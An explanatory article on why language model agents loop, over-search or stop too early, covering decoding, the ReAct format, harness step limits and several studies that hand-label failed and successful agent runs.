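# Loops and failure to stop in language model agents

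## How an agent reasons, acts and ends a run

A language model agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, such as a web search or a shell command, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. People use such agents to answer questions using the web, write software and handle customer requests. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last. For most tasks, nobody can say beforehand how many steps a run should take. Some agents repeat a step long after it has stopped helping, or keep gathering material when they could already answer, while others answer with too little information. Researchers have described these failures since at least 2022, when the paper that introduced ReAct, now a standard agent design, included examples of runs that had become stuck.

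### Predicting text one token at a time

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, and can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is cut down to four words. The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software then picks one of the four, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model writes everything this way, including plans and commands, and each new token depends on the tokens it has already produced.

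The picking goes by the name of decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is deterministic, so the same model with the same text always produces the same continuation, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the results as generic and often quite repetitive. The usual alternative is sampling, a weighted draw in which "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. A setting known as temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. The model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each token, and the temperature T enters when the software converts the scores into probabilities:

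pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely token, and near zero, sampling is effectively greedy decoding. Higher values make the probabilities more even.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, apply the formula to a customer-support agent. In their toy example the four candidate tokens are four actions, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

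| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | under 1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

If the scores stayed the same over five choices in a row, greedy decoding would look up the order all five times. Sampling would look it up all five times in about half of runs at a temperature of 0.5, one run in ten at 1.0 and one in fifty at 2.0. A real agent's scores change after every step because the text has grown, but these differences are why decoding is one of the first things to check when an agent repeats itself.

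### From model to agent

A language model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into actions. De Macedo (2026) argues in *What makes a harness a harness* that any harness needs four things: a cycle of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; some management of the text that reaches the model; and controls, such as limits and checks, that work whether or not the model follows instructions. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two programs for writing software, both meet this definition.

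In each round, the harness sends the model the task and the history so far. The model writes text, and the harness carries out any action it finds there. The tool or environment returns text, called the observation. The harness adds the action and observation to the history and calls the model again. A difference of one token can therefore change everything after it. For example, if the model writes a different search term, a different page comes back, and every later step builds on that page.

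Engineers usually call this routine the agent loop. The name is ambiguous, because "loop" can also mean a malfunction in which an agent repeats the same or equivalent steps without progress. "The agent's cycle" is a clearer name for the routine that every agent performs.

### The ReAct format

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, describe the cycle in a notation that later work has kept. Before step t the agent has a context

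cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

which is the sequence of all observations o and actions a up to that point. The agent chooses its next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that assigns a probability to each action given the context. The language model supplies the policy.

An ordinary agent chooses from a set A of actions that the environment can execute. ReAct enlarges the set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An item from L is a thought, a sentence or two in which the model splits the task into parts, records what an observation contained or identifies what to look for next. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It changes only the context, which becomes cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), so that later steps can use it. The method needed no training. The prompt, the text that the model receives at the start, contained a few worked examples, and Google's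 PaLM-540B model continued in the same format.

Three test sets recur throughout the research on loops. HotpotQA consists of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages to answer. FEVER presents a claim, and the agent must say whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or contains too little to tell. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, where the agent types commands to find, clean, heat or move objects.

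For HotpotQA and FEVER, the agent had three actions. The action search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name or, if no such page exists, the names of up to five similar ones. The action lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find command in a web browser. The third, finish[answer], submits an answer and ends the run. Yao and colleagues made these tools weak so that the agent would have to reason its way to the right page.

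In one of the prompt's handwritten examples, the agent is asked for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) The question has two hops because the agent must identify the area before it can find the elevation. The agent sets out this plan in its first thought, and its first action is search[Colorado orogeny]. In its second thought, it notes that the page's opening sentences don't mention an eastern sector. It then uses lookup[eastern sector] and finds that the sector extends into the High Plains, which completes the first hop.

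The next action, search[High Plains], returns only that the name refers to two distinct regions. The agent reasons that it needs the American one, and search[High Plains (United States)] returns a passage with the elevation range, around 1,800 to 7,000 feet. In its last thought, the agent concludes that this answers the question, and it ends the run with finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] after five thoughts and five actions.

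### The two ways a run ends

That run ended because the model generated a finish action. The model predicts a finish action token by token, like any other text, and could generate another search instead. The ReAct format doesn't check whether the context holds enough evidence for an answer. Current harnesses often work the same way. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) sends each model output either to a tool or to final delivery, and its cycle ends when the model "elects to deliver rather than act".

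If the model never finishes, the harness has to end the run. Yao and colleagues set a limit of seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER. When a run reached the limit without an answer, one version of their system used a majority vote among answers that the model had reasoned out without searching. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits that software for building agents now offers, including maximum numbers of turns, timeouts, caps on retries and budgets. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for instance, raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. In ALFWorld, the game signals when the task is complete, so the harness can stop the run then, but an agent that never completes the task continues until it reaches a limit.

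Until the run ends, every step the model has written goes back to it as input, although harnesses for long tasks may compact this history. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* checks after each tool result whether the history has passed a threshold for compaction. Before that point, an agent that has tried something four times has all four attempts and their results in its context. In principle, it can therefore notice the repetition, but the model also predicts its next step from text that includes those attempts.

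Greedy decoding, which Yao and colleagues used, always produces the same output for the same input. This alone does not explain a loop, because each step adds to the agent's history, so a looping agent repeats an action even though its input has changed.

### Loops, over-searching and premature stopping

In the simplest loop, an agent repeats the same step exactly. In one ALFWorld run that Yao and colleagues published, the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The agent was a variant of ReAct whose thoughts could only state the current goal. It picked up a knife, put it on the countertop without washing it, and then repeated the same thought and command five more times. Each time, the game returned "Nothing happens."

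A loop can also span several actions. In the shortest case, an agent alternates between two actions, as when it goes back and forth between two pages and finds nothing on either. Another agent, which wrote no thoughts, repeated a cycle of six commands on the same knife task. It went to three countertops in a fixed order and tried to clean or pick up a knife at each one, although it had never gone to the sink. No two consecutive commands were the same, so a check that compared each action only with the previous one would have missed the loop.

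A loop is even harder to detect when the agent rewords its queries. An agent on the Colorado question might search for "High Plains elevation", then "elevation of the High Plains", then "High Plains altitude", and get the same useless suggestions each time. The three strings differ, but the agent is looking for the same information, so an observer has to compare the queries' meanings or results to recognise the loop.

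An agent can over-search without repeating itself. Suppose the agent had read the passage with the elevations and then opened the pages on the Great Plains, Colorado and plate tectonics before answering. Each page would bring in new text, but the expected gain would no longer justify the extra steps. To identify this fault, one has to know what the agent already had in its context at that point.

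Premature stopping is the opposite error, in which an agent answers or gives up before it has enough evidence. In one example, a ReAct agent had to answer a HotpotQA question about which of two board games, San Marco or About Time, came out first. Its search for San Marco returned a district of Venice, and its search for About Time returned no page. It then wrote that About Time was a 2013 film, concluded that San Marco was older, and finished without having found either game. The answer matched the answer key, so the run would count as a success if scored only on its final answer. Yao and colleagues classed it as a false positive only because they read the steps.

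Some repetition is necessary. An agent that has started a software build may check its status ten times and learn each time that it is still running, so the record shows ten identical steps with identical results even though the build is progressing. A request that timed out may succeed on the second attempt because the server has recovered, and de Macedo includes retry logic for such temporary faults among the components of a harness. Hou and colleagues wrote a program that scans agents' code for unbounded repetition, and they had to filter out legitimate patterns such as fetching a long list page by page.

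The full ReAct agent, which did complete the knife task, also looks repetitive. It issued eleven "go to" commands in a row, to six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops, before it found a knife, but each move could have revealed one. Repetition is useful when the world, or the agent's knowledge of it, may have changed since the last attempt. You can't tell whether this is the case from the wording of the action alone. For example, it makes sense to keep requesting the status of a build while it is running, but not after it has crashed.

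"Hallucination" usually means that a model asserts facts or states of the world without support, as with the 2013 film, which no page in the run mentioned. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which presents an early method where agents write analyses of their own failures, instead uses the word for an agent that keeps issuing the same action and receiving the same response. By that definition, the agent with the unwashed knife would count as hallucinating, but the agent with the board games would not.

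## What the ReAct authors found in its failed runs

The ReAct agent built on PaLM-540B answered 27.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly. The same model scored 29.4% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which it writes out its reasoning and answers from memory. Access to Wikipedia had not raised the score, so Yao and colleagues read individual runs to see how the two methods differed.

### Two hundred labelled runs

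The ReAct authors randomly drew 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each method and labelled all 200 by hand. A run was correct if its answer exactly matched the answer key. Each percentage in the results is a share of one method's correct or incorrect runs, not of all its runs.

| Answer | Label | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound reasoning and facts (true positive) | 94% | 86% |
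| Correct | Invented reasoning or facts (false positive) | 6% | 14% |
| Incorrect | Reasoning error, including failure to escape repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Incorrect | Search returned nothing, or nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Incorrect | Invented reasoning or facts ("hallucination") | 0% | 56% |
| Incorrect | Label ambiguity: right answer, but not an exact match | 29% | 28% |

Invented content was the main cause of failure for chain-of-thought, accounting for 56% of its failed runs. In one run, the model was asked when a scientific journal from an organisation in the Bronx first appeared, and it answered 1916 instead of the answer key's 1909. None of ReAct's failed runs received this label, which Yao and colleagues credit to its access to an outside source. With 50 runs in each group, the gap is far too large to be chance. The difference in false positives is weaker evidence, because 6%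 and 14% of 50 are three runs and seven.

ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting failed about equally often, but ReAct made more reasoning errors. These errors account for failures in roughly 34% of all ReAct runs and 11% of all chain-of-thought runs. In a typical chain-of-thought error, the model wrote that Danny Green was born in 1987 and James Worthy in 1961, then concluded that Green was older. The authors attribute ReAct's errors to its format, because alternating thoughts, actions and observations left the model less freedom in how it built an argument.

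Failures from label ambiguity reflect the scoring more than the agent. In one run, ReAct answered "Israeli" where the answer key had "Israel-American". Another question was about the size of a hotel that had since grown, and ReAct found the newer figure while the key was out of date. Without the ambiguous cases, reasoning errors account for about two thirds of ReAct's failures and useless searches for the other third.

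### Repeated thoughts and actions

Yao and colleagues describe a frequent error pattern, specific to ReAct, in which the model repeats its previous thoughts and actions. They classed it as a reasoning error because the model had failed to work out a suitable next action and leave the loop. They didn't count loops separately, so loops make up an unknown part of the 47% attributed to reasoning errors. *Focused ReAct* (Li, Xu and Chen, 2024) also names repeated actions as one of the method's two main problems on question answering.

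In a footnote, ReAct names greedy decoding as the suspected cause and suggests that a better procedure, such as beam search, might help. Beam search develops several candidate texts side by side and chooses the one with the highest overall probability.

The suspicion about greedy decoding is reasonable, since sampling would sometimes break a repetition that greedy decoding continues. But it doesn't explain why the model still assigns the same action the highest probability after several useless results.

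The paper does not test the idea. Its ALFWorld experiments also used greedy decoding for every prompted agent. Only BUTLER, an older agent trained on expert demonstrations, used beam search there, and it differed from ReAct in too many ways to isolate the effect of decoding. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) later found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that a higher temperature reduces loops in written reasoning but is only a stopgap.

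### How a search derails a run

Yao and colleagues found that failed searches derailed the model's reasoning and made it hard for the model to recover and reformulate its thoughts. After a failed search, a ReAct agent must think of a new query, but the search has added only a failed attempt to its context and no new facts. A chain-of-thought model doesn't depend on search results and can always continue from memory.

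The search tool made these failures likely because it needed the exact name of a page. In one published example, the question was garbled: "What does the goddess associated with the goddess frigg consists of what tales?" The agent searched for "goddess frigg", and the tool found no such page and suggested five others, including "Frigg" and "Baldr". The agent then sensibly decided to search for Frigg, but the first search had used one of its seven steps and returned only page names.

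One of the six worked examples in the prompt shows the same recovery. A search for Adam Clayton Powell finds no page, and the next action uses "Adam Clayton Powell (film)" from the suggestions. Despite this example, useless searches accounted for 23% of the failures.

A search error and a reasoning error can overlap. A run in which the agent gets an empty result and then sends the same query three more times fits both labels. The percentages add up to about 100, so each run apparently received one label, but ReAct gives no rule for choosing between the two when both fit.

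### A failed run, step by step

One run that the authors labelled a reasoning error began with a question about the musical *Hairspray*. The question named nine performers, from Harvey Fierstein to Marissa Jaret Winokur, and asked for the middle name of the actress cast alongside them. The short way to find her is to look up the show's cast and see which actress the question leaves out.

In its first thought, the agent planned to search for all nine performers, find the actress who had appeared with them, and then look up her middle name. Its first action was search[Harvey Fierstein], which returned the opening of his page. In its second thought, it noted that Fierstein is an actor, playwright and screenwriter, which doesn't help with the question, and chose Linda Hart next. Its second action was search[Linda Hart].

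The appendix prints only representative steps, and its record of this run ends there. If the agent had kept searching for one performer per step, it would have reached the seven-step limit with two names left. It might have found the missing actress by luck on another performer's page, but nothing in the plan made that likely.

These searches all differ and each returns new text, so a check for repeated actions would miss the problem. The agent is still stuck, because it keeps following a bad plan after the first page didn't help. The 47% therefore includes runs that made no progress for reasons other than repetition.

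### The limits of seven and five steps

Yao and colleagues limited ReAct to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because, they write, more steps did not improve its performance. They report in a footnote that, of the runs with a correct final answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER took that many steps. ReAct scored 27.4% on HotpotQA, so it took all seven steps and answered correctly on only about one question in 430.

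This is good evidence that a higher step limit would have helped this agent little on these questions, but much weaker evidence about longer searches in general. The footnote gives the share of correct runs that were long, but the value of a long search depends on the share of long runs that were correct. If very few runs produced an answer at step seven, the 0.84% would be low even if most of those answers were right.

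The prompt may also have shaped the figure. Five of its six worked examples finish at the third action, and the longest finishes at the fifth. A model that imitates these examples may answer around the same point, and it has no example of a search that succeeds after eight or ten steps. The tools also returned only a few sentences at a time, so an agent with better tools might benefit more from its later steps.

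The footnote also cannot show whether the successful runs could have been shorter. A run that answered correctly at step five may already have had the answer in its context at step three.

Different tasks need different step limits. In ALFWorld, even an expert can need more than 50 steps. *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023), which provides code for running the method with GPT-3, allows 49 turns per ALFWorld game, counting thoughts. For HotpotQA, it stops after seven steps and submits an empty answer, which is scored as wrong. A loop therefore gets the same score as a sound search that was one step short of the answer.

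### A vote when ReAct has no answer

Since a missing answer scores nothing, even a guess would be an improvement. When ReAct reached its step limit without answering, Yao and colleagues fell back on a method called self-consistency. They had the model write 21 separate chains of thought at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common answer. They also tried the reverse order, starting with self-consistency and switching to ReAct if the most common answer appeared in fewer than half of the samples.

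| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct alone | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Vote alone | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, then vote if no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, then ReAct if no clear winner | 34.2% | 64.6% |

On HotpotQA, the fallback raised ReAct's score by 7.7 points, but it beat the vote alone by only 1.7 points. That lead is small for this benchmark, since two reported scores for ReAct with PaLM-540B differ by more. *ReAct Prompting* lists 29.4% on a random sample of 500 questions, two points above the figure in the main results.

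The gain also gives a rough idea of how often the agent failed to stop by itself, which the paper doesn't report. The vote only fills in missing answers, so it can't replace a correct one. If both scores come from the same ReAct runs, every extra correct answer belongs to a run that had reached the limit, so at least 7.7% of runs reached it. If the vote was as accurate on those questions as it was overall, the share would be about 23%, or nearly a third of ReAct's failures. The true share may be higher, because questions the agent fails on are probably harder than average for the vote too. Some of these runs would have been loops, and others long searches like the one for the cast of *Hairspray*.

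The fallback does not shorten a loop, because the agent still uses all seven steps before the vote begins. The vote then samples up to 21 more chains of thought. However, both combinations matched the accuracy of the 21-sample vote with only three to five samples.

### Limits of the labels

The paper had no category for over-searching or premature stopping. An agent that found the answer at step three and read three more pages before giving it would count as a true positive, just like one that answered immediately. Some false positives, such as the board-game run, are examples of premature stopping.

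The percentages for ReAct's failures don't fit a sample of 50 runs, in which every share would be an even percentage. The table gives 47%, 23% and 29%. These figures would fit 24, 12 and 15 runs out of 51, each rounded down, but Yao and colleagues don't give the counts. The small sample matters more than this discrepancy. With about 50 runs, a result of 47% is compatible with a true share from about 33% to 61%. The authors also don't report whether a second person checked the labels.

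The 0% figure for invented content applies only to ReAct's failed HotpotQA runs. In an ALFWorld run from the same paper, the agent failed after a thought that contained an invented statement. When a person deleted that statement and added hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task.

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) point out in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* that the provider of PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, has withdrawn it, so nobody can rerun the original experiment. Later models also get stuck in loops. In ALFWorld, Bhambri and colleagues saw Llama-3.1-8B repeat incorrect actions until it used up its step budget, and it completed none of the tasks. *ReflAct* (2025), which compares agents built on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, also describes a ReAct run in ALFWorld that failed because of a loop.

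### Dependence on the prompt's examples

The same research group had already questioned where ReAct's gains came from. In the original ALFWorld experiments, the prompt always contained two worked examples of the type of task the agent was about to attempt, such as two cleaning tasks before a cleaning task. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) replaced both with examples of a different type in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. The success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 23.3% to zero for GPT-4 and from 56.6% to 6.6% for Claude Opus, although all the task types use largely the same commands.

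Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance comes mainly from the similarity between the examples and the task. The content of the thoughts often mattered less. When they replaced the thoughts in the examples with an empty phrase about taking a deep breath, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose slightly, to 30%. Claude Opus's rate dropped to 30% under the same change, so the thoughts did matter for that model.

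Their result suggests that the mix of failures in the hand-labelled runs could also depend on the six examples in the HotpotQA prompt, though they did not test HotpotQA or count loops. One of their variations is relevant to repetition. They noticed that the ALFWorld examples never included a failed command, so the model had no example of what to do after the reply "Nothing happens", which the agent with the unwashed knife received repeatedly. When they added two failed commands to the examples, success rose from 27.6% to 43.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 23.3% to 50% for GPT-4, but fell from 56.6% to 53.3% for Claude Opus. They measured only success, so it is unknown whether the two GPT models improved by looping less.

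## What later studies of labelled runs found

Yao and colleagues didn't count loops separately, but later researchers made repetition a separate category and studied newer models. One group also checked successful runs for repetition, which is necessary for judging whether repetition is a sign of failure.

### GPT-4 repeated itself, o1 gave up

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tests agents on software tasks that take skilled people from a second to 30 hours. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sampled 31 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4 and 32 by an agent built on o1, a later OpenAI model. They read the transcripts and gave each run one label.

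| Reason for failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Premature task abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect mental maths or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

A run counted as repeating failed actions if the agent kept doing something that made no progress, such as running a command that always gave the same error, and did not try another approach. Premature abandonment meant that the agent quit and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer. Often it had not yet seen all the code or information it needed, so this category largely matches premature stopping.

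Repetition accounts for 39% of GPT-4's failures and 6% of o1's. The samples are small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kwa and colleagues take it as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes.

The rise in abandonment is less certain. Each run has only one label, so when one cause becomes rarer, the other causes' shares go up. Without the repetition runs, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%), a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small.

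Kwa and colleagues add that o1's failures may come from harder tasks, since it completed more tasks than GPT-4 and those it still failed were more difficult on average. An agent may have more reason to submit unfinished work when a task is hard. Hard tasks may also produce fewer of the plain error messages that GPT-4 got stuck on, for example if the code runs but gives the wrong result. They also say that the high rate of abandonment may be peculiar to o1.

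The two agents also ran in different harnesses. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time, and the harness ran it. At each step, o1 wrote six candidate commands. To add variety, three of them ignored its current plan. It then scored each candidate twice, and the harness ran the one with the best average. Kwa and colleagues chose this design because o1 had seemed to struggle with tools and feedback. The design gives the agent several chances per step to avoid repeating itself, so the harness may account for part of the drop from 12 runs to two.

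A single label can also leave out part of what happened in a run. In one of METR's published examples, GPT-4 Turbo put a misplaced backslash into a Python file, tried many times to fix the resulting error and then gave up, so the run included both repetition and abandonment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar trouble with a file, and several of its edits failed in much the same way, but it then rewrote the file from scratch and solved the problem. The two runs would have looked alike for several steps.

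### Loops in teams of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents that send messages to one another. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. These agents have to recognise when each conversation is over as well as when the task is finished.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in these systems. Six experts first read about 150 runs, which averaged over 15,000 lines of text each, and noted what went wrong. Then, in each of three rounds, three annotators independently labelled five runs, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

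Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

OpenAI's o1 labelled the full dataset of 1,642 runs from seven systems, on programming, mathematics and general tasks. In a check against the experts, o1 matched 94% of their judgements but missed roughly a quarter of the failures they had marked. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Most kinds of failure are absent from most runs, so two labellers who usually answer "absent" will often agree by chance, here about 74% of the time.

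Three of the 14 kinds concern repetition or stopping. The percentages come from the October 2025 version of the paper:

| Kind of failure | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Needlessly repeating steps that are already complete | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Not recognising what should end the interaction | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | Ending before the agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the objectives | 6.2% |

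Step repetition is the most common of the 14 kinds, at 15.7%. That figure is apparently its share of all labels rather than the share of runs that contained it, because a run can have several labels and the 14 percentages add up to 100.

Step repetition and unawareness of termination together make up 28.1% of the MAST labels, over four times the share of premature termination. In METR's o1 sample, premature abandonment was eight times as common as repetition. The models, tasks and harnesses all differ, so it is unclear from the comparison which of them is responsible. The two studies also defined repetition differently. METR counted repeats of failed actions, while MAST counts repeats of completed steps.

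The balance also depends on which runs are in the sample. A diagram in the same version of the paper gives different percentages, apparently from an earlier stage of the project: 11.5% for step repetition, 6.5% for unawareness of termination and 8.6% for premature termination. By those figures, going on too long is only about twice as common as ending too early.

The seven systems had different weaknesses. OpenManus tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent's main faults were repetition and incorrect checking of its own work. AppWorld often ended too early. Cemri and colleagues suggest this may be because a supervisor directs the other agents without a fixed workflow, which makes it less obvious when the task is over.

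Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, studied 204 runs on 34 programming tasks, using three systems with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Three authors reviewed the logs of the 104 failures and sorted the causes into 19 types. The types include endlessly repeating failed sub-tasks and reaching the limit on rounds, but the paper's text doesn't give counts for either.

In one example from Lu and colleagues, an agent requested a column of data but left a space out of the column's name, and got an error. It then tried to retrieve the whole row, which came back empty. It kept failing until it reached the limit, changing its approach but never correcting the column name.

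### Repetition in runs that succeed

The samples from METR and from Lu and colleagues contain only failed runs. If repetition appears in 39% of an agent's failures, it could be just as common in its successes. IBM's work on ITBench, a benchmark for diagnosing and fixing faults in computer systems, allows a comparison between failed and successful runs.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested ReAct agents on incidents in an online service. The agents were given alerts, logs and measurements, and had to identify the component that caused each incident. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, about 12% of tool calls duplicated an earlier call. The paper plots the rates for other models but doesn't state the figures.

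Jha and colleagues report that the vast majority of repeated calls were failed calls, which an agent might repeat without correcting the arguments. An agent might also reasonably fetch the same data again to examine it in light of new evidence, but they found no case in which doing so was productive.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of applying the MAST categories to 310 runs: 100 with Gemini 3 Flash and 105 each with Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition appeared in 71% of Gemini's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, and in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs.

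Repeated steps appeared in 71% of Gemini's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so a harness that stopped every run with a repeated step would stop a larger share of successful runs than failed ones. Checking for incorrect verification, where the agent wrongly confirms its own result, would be far more useful, because that fault appeared in 14% of successful runs and 66% of failed ones.

There is only weak evidence for Sebin and colleagues' suggestion that Gemini sometimes fails because it doesn't iterate enough. With only 100 runs, a gap of 12 points could be chance, regardless of how many runs succeeded. The result is better evidence that repetition in a Gemini run is a poor predictor of how the run will end.

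They explain the harmless repetition by saying that an agent may query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. But in the set-up Jha and colleagues describe, the agent worked from a read-only snapshot of data, so a second query could not reveal any change. If the 310 runs used that set-up, a repeated query could help only when the agent had learned something in the meantime, or when the harness had shortened the first result and the agent needed the details again.

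The labels record whether a run contains needless repetition, so a single duplicated query may count as much as 40 in a row. A long loop could therefore still be a strong sign of failure. Longer runs also have more chances to repeat a step, and a successful diagnosis may take more steps than a hasty wrong one.

Jha and colleagues counted 86 instances of step repetition for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini, which was much more accurate. A weaker model may repeat itself more often, even if repetition doesn't distinguish one model's failures from its successes. These counts need some caution, because if at least 59% of the 100 Gemini runs contained repetition, a count covering all of them would be at least 59.

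Errors in stopping were more closely linked to failure. Sebin and colleagues report that, for Kimi-K2, premature termination rose by 46% and unawareness of termination conditions by 43%. These are apparently percentage-point differences between failed and successful runs, since the researchers describe Gemini's rise in incorrect verification from 14% to 66% as 52%. Kimi-K2 thus had trouble both with stopping too early and with going on too long.

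Kimi-K2 could also get stuck without repeating a step. In roughly a quarter of its failed runs, it drifted away from the task, often by abandoning the incident to debug its own scripts after a tool call returned a minor error.

Jha and colleagues report overall MAST percentages for their own runs that are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues in every category, including 15.7% for step repetition. The figures were probably copied from the earlier paper, so they don't independently confirm its results.

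### Repeated actions often follow an earlier mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined individual steps in 2,518 runs, because a label for a whole run doesn't record what happened before the agent began to repeat itself. The agent worked in a computer terminal in 1,851 runs, repaired software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers released a selection of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

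Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third resolved disagreements. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it occurred at. For the terminal and software runs, the researchers also had a label for every step, which they checked against the datasets the runs came from.

The study counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed the state of the task, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path to a solution. Reading alone did not count, so an agent could waste steps by opening the same file ten times without the labels recording a mistake. The study therefore probably misses much over-searching.

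Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs into categories. It also judged whether each one was a fresh error or a consequence of an earlier one. The largest families of mistakes, and the family for termination, were:

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Fresh errors within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% |
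| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Termination | 2.7% | 62% |

In the action family, the category "repeated same action" means that the agent reran a failed action without any meaningful change. It is one of the most common in that family, but Rahman and colleagues show its share only as a bar in a chart, without a number. The share must be under 24%, because the most common mistake of all, a flawed strategy, is in the planning family, and that whole family makes up 24.0%.

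Rahman and colleagues conclude that repeated actions usually result from a mistake several steps earlier. For example, an agent may wrongly assume that a program is installed, then repeatedly run a command that needs it. This is partly true by definition, since an agent can rerun a failed action only after an action has failed. But the first mistakes in the runs are also consistent with this conclusion. Reasoning and planning errors make up 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes, while action errors make up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes.

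A run can contain dozens of wrong actions but normally ends only once, so the small share of termination mistakes doesn't show that agents usually stopped at the right time. The 189 termination mistakes include both stopping too early and failing to stop. If each occurred in a different run, they would affect about one in six of the 1,088 terminal and software runs with a mistake.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Most clusters were short, however. At these rates, an unbroken series of wrong steps lasts about 1.7 steps on average in software repair and 2.4 in the terminal, although those averages could include a few very long loops.

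### Agents rarely notice a mistake unaided

In 38.5% of runs that contained a mistake, the agent never acknowledged the first one. When it did, the environment had usually returned an error message. Agents noticed a mistake without such a message in only about one run in seven. These figures come from language models that read the agents' written reasoning, so they may miss cases where an agent changed course without writing down why.

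Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to the outcome. In software repair, agents solved the task in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed. In terminal tasks, they succeeded in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they had not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two settings to feedback. Tests show a software agent whether its repair is right, while a terminal task often provides no such check.

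This matters for loops because an agent may notice that it is stuck and still fail to find a better approach. One of the study's categories, "failed to adapt", covers agents that recognised trouble but did not change their approach. However, agents may be more likely to notice serious mistakes than minor ones. If so, noticing could help even though agents recover equally often whether or not they notice, because the mistakes they notice would be harder to recover from.

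### The categories affect what a study finds

As a second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash sorted the same mistakes. The two models agreed fairly well on the family (kappa 0.66) and on whether a mistake was fresh or a consequence of an earlier one (0.64), but their kappa on the exact category was only 0.30. Rahman and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from single categories. They don't publish an exact share for "repeated same action", and with agreement this low it would mean little.

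Two judges can describe the same loop correctly and still label it differently, because a loop can fit several categories. An agent that keeps running a broken command has repeated the same action, but it may also have failed to adapt or reasoned in circles. Another category, "failed to stop", covers an agent that is stuck looping and not converging.

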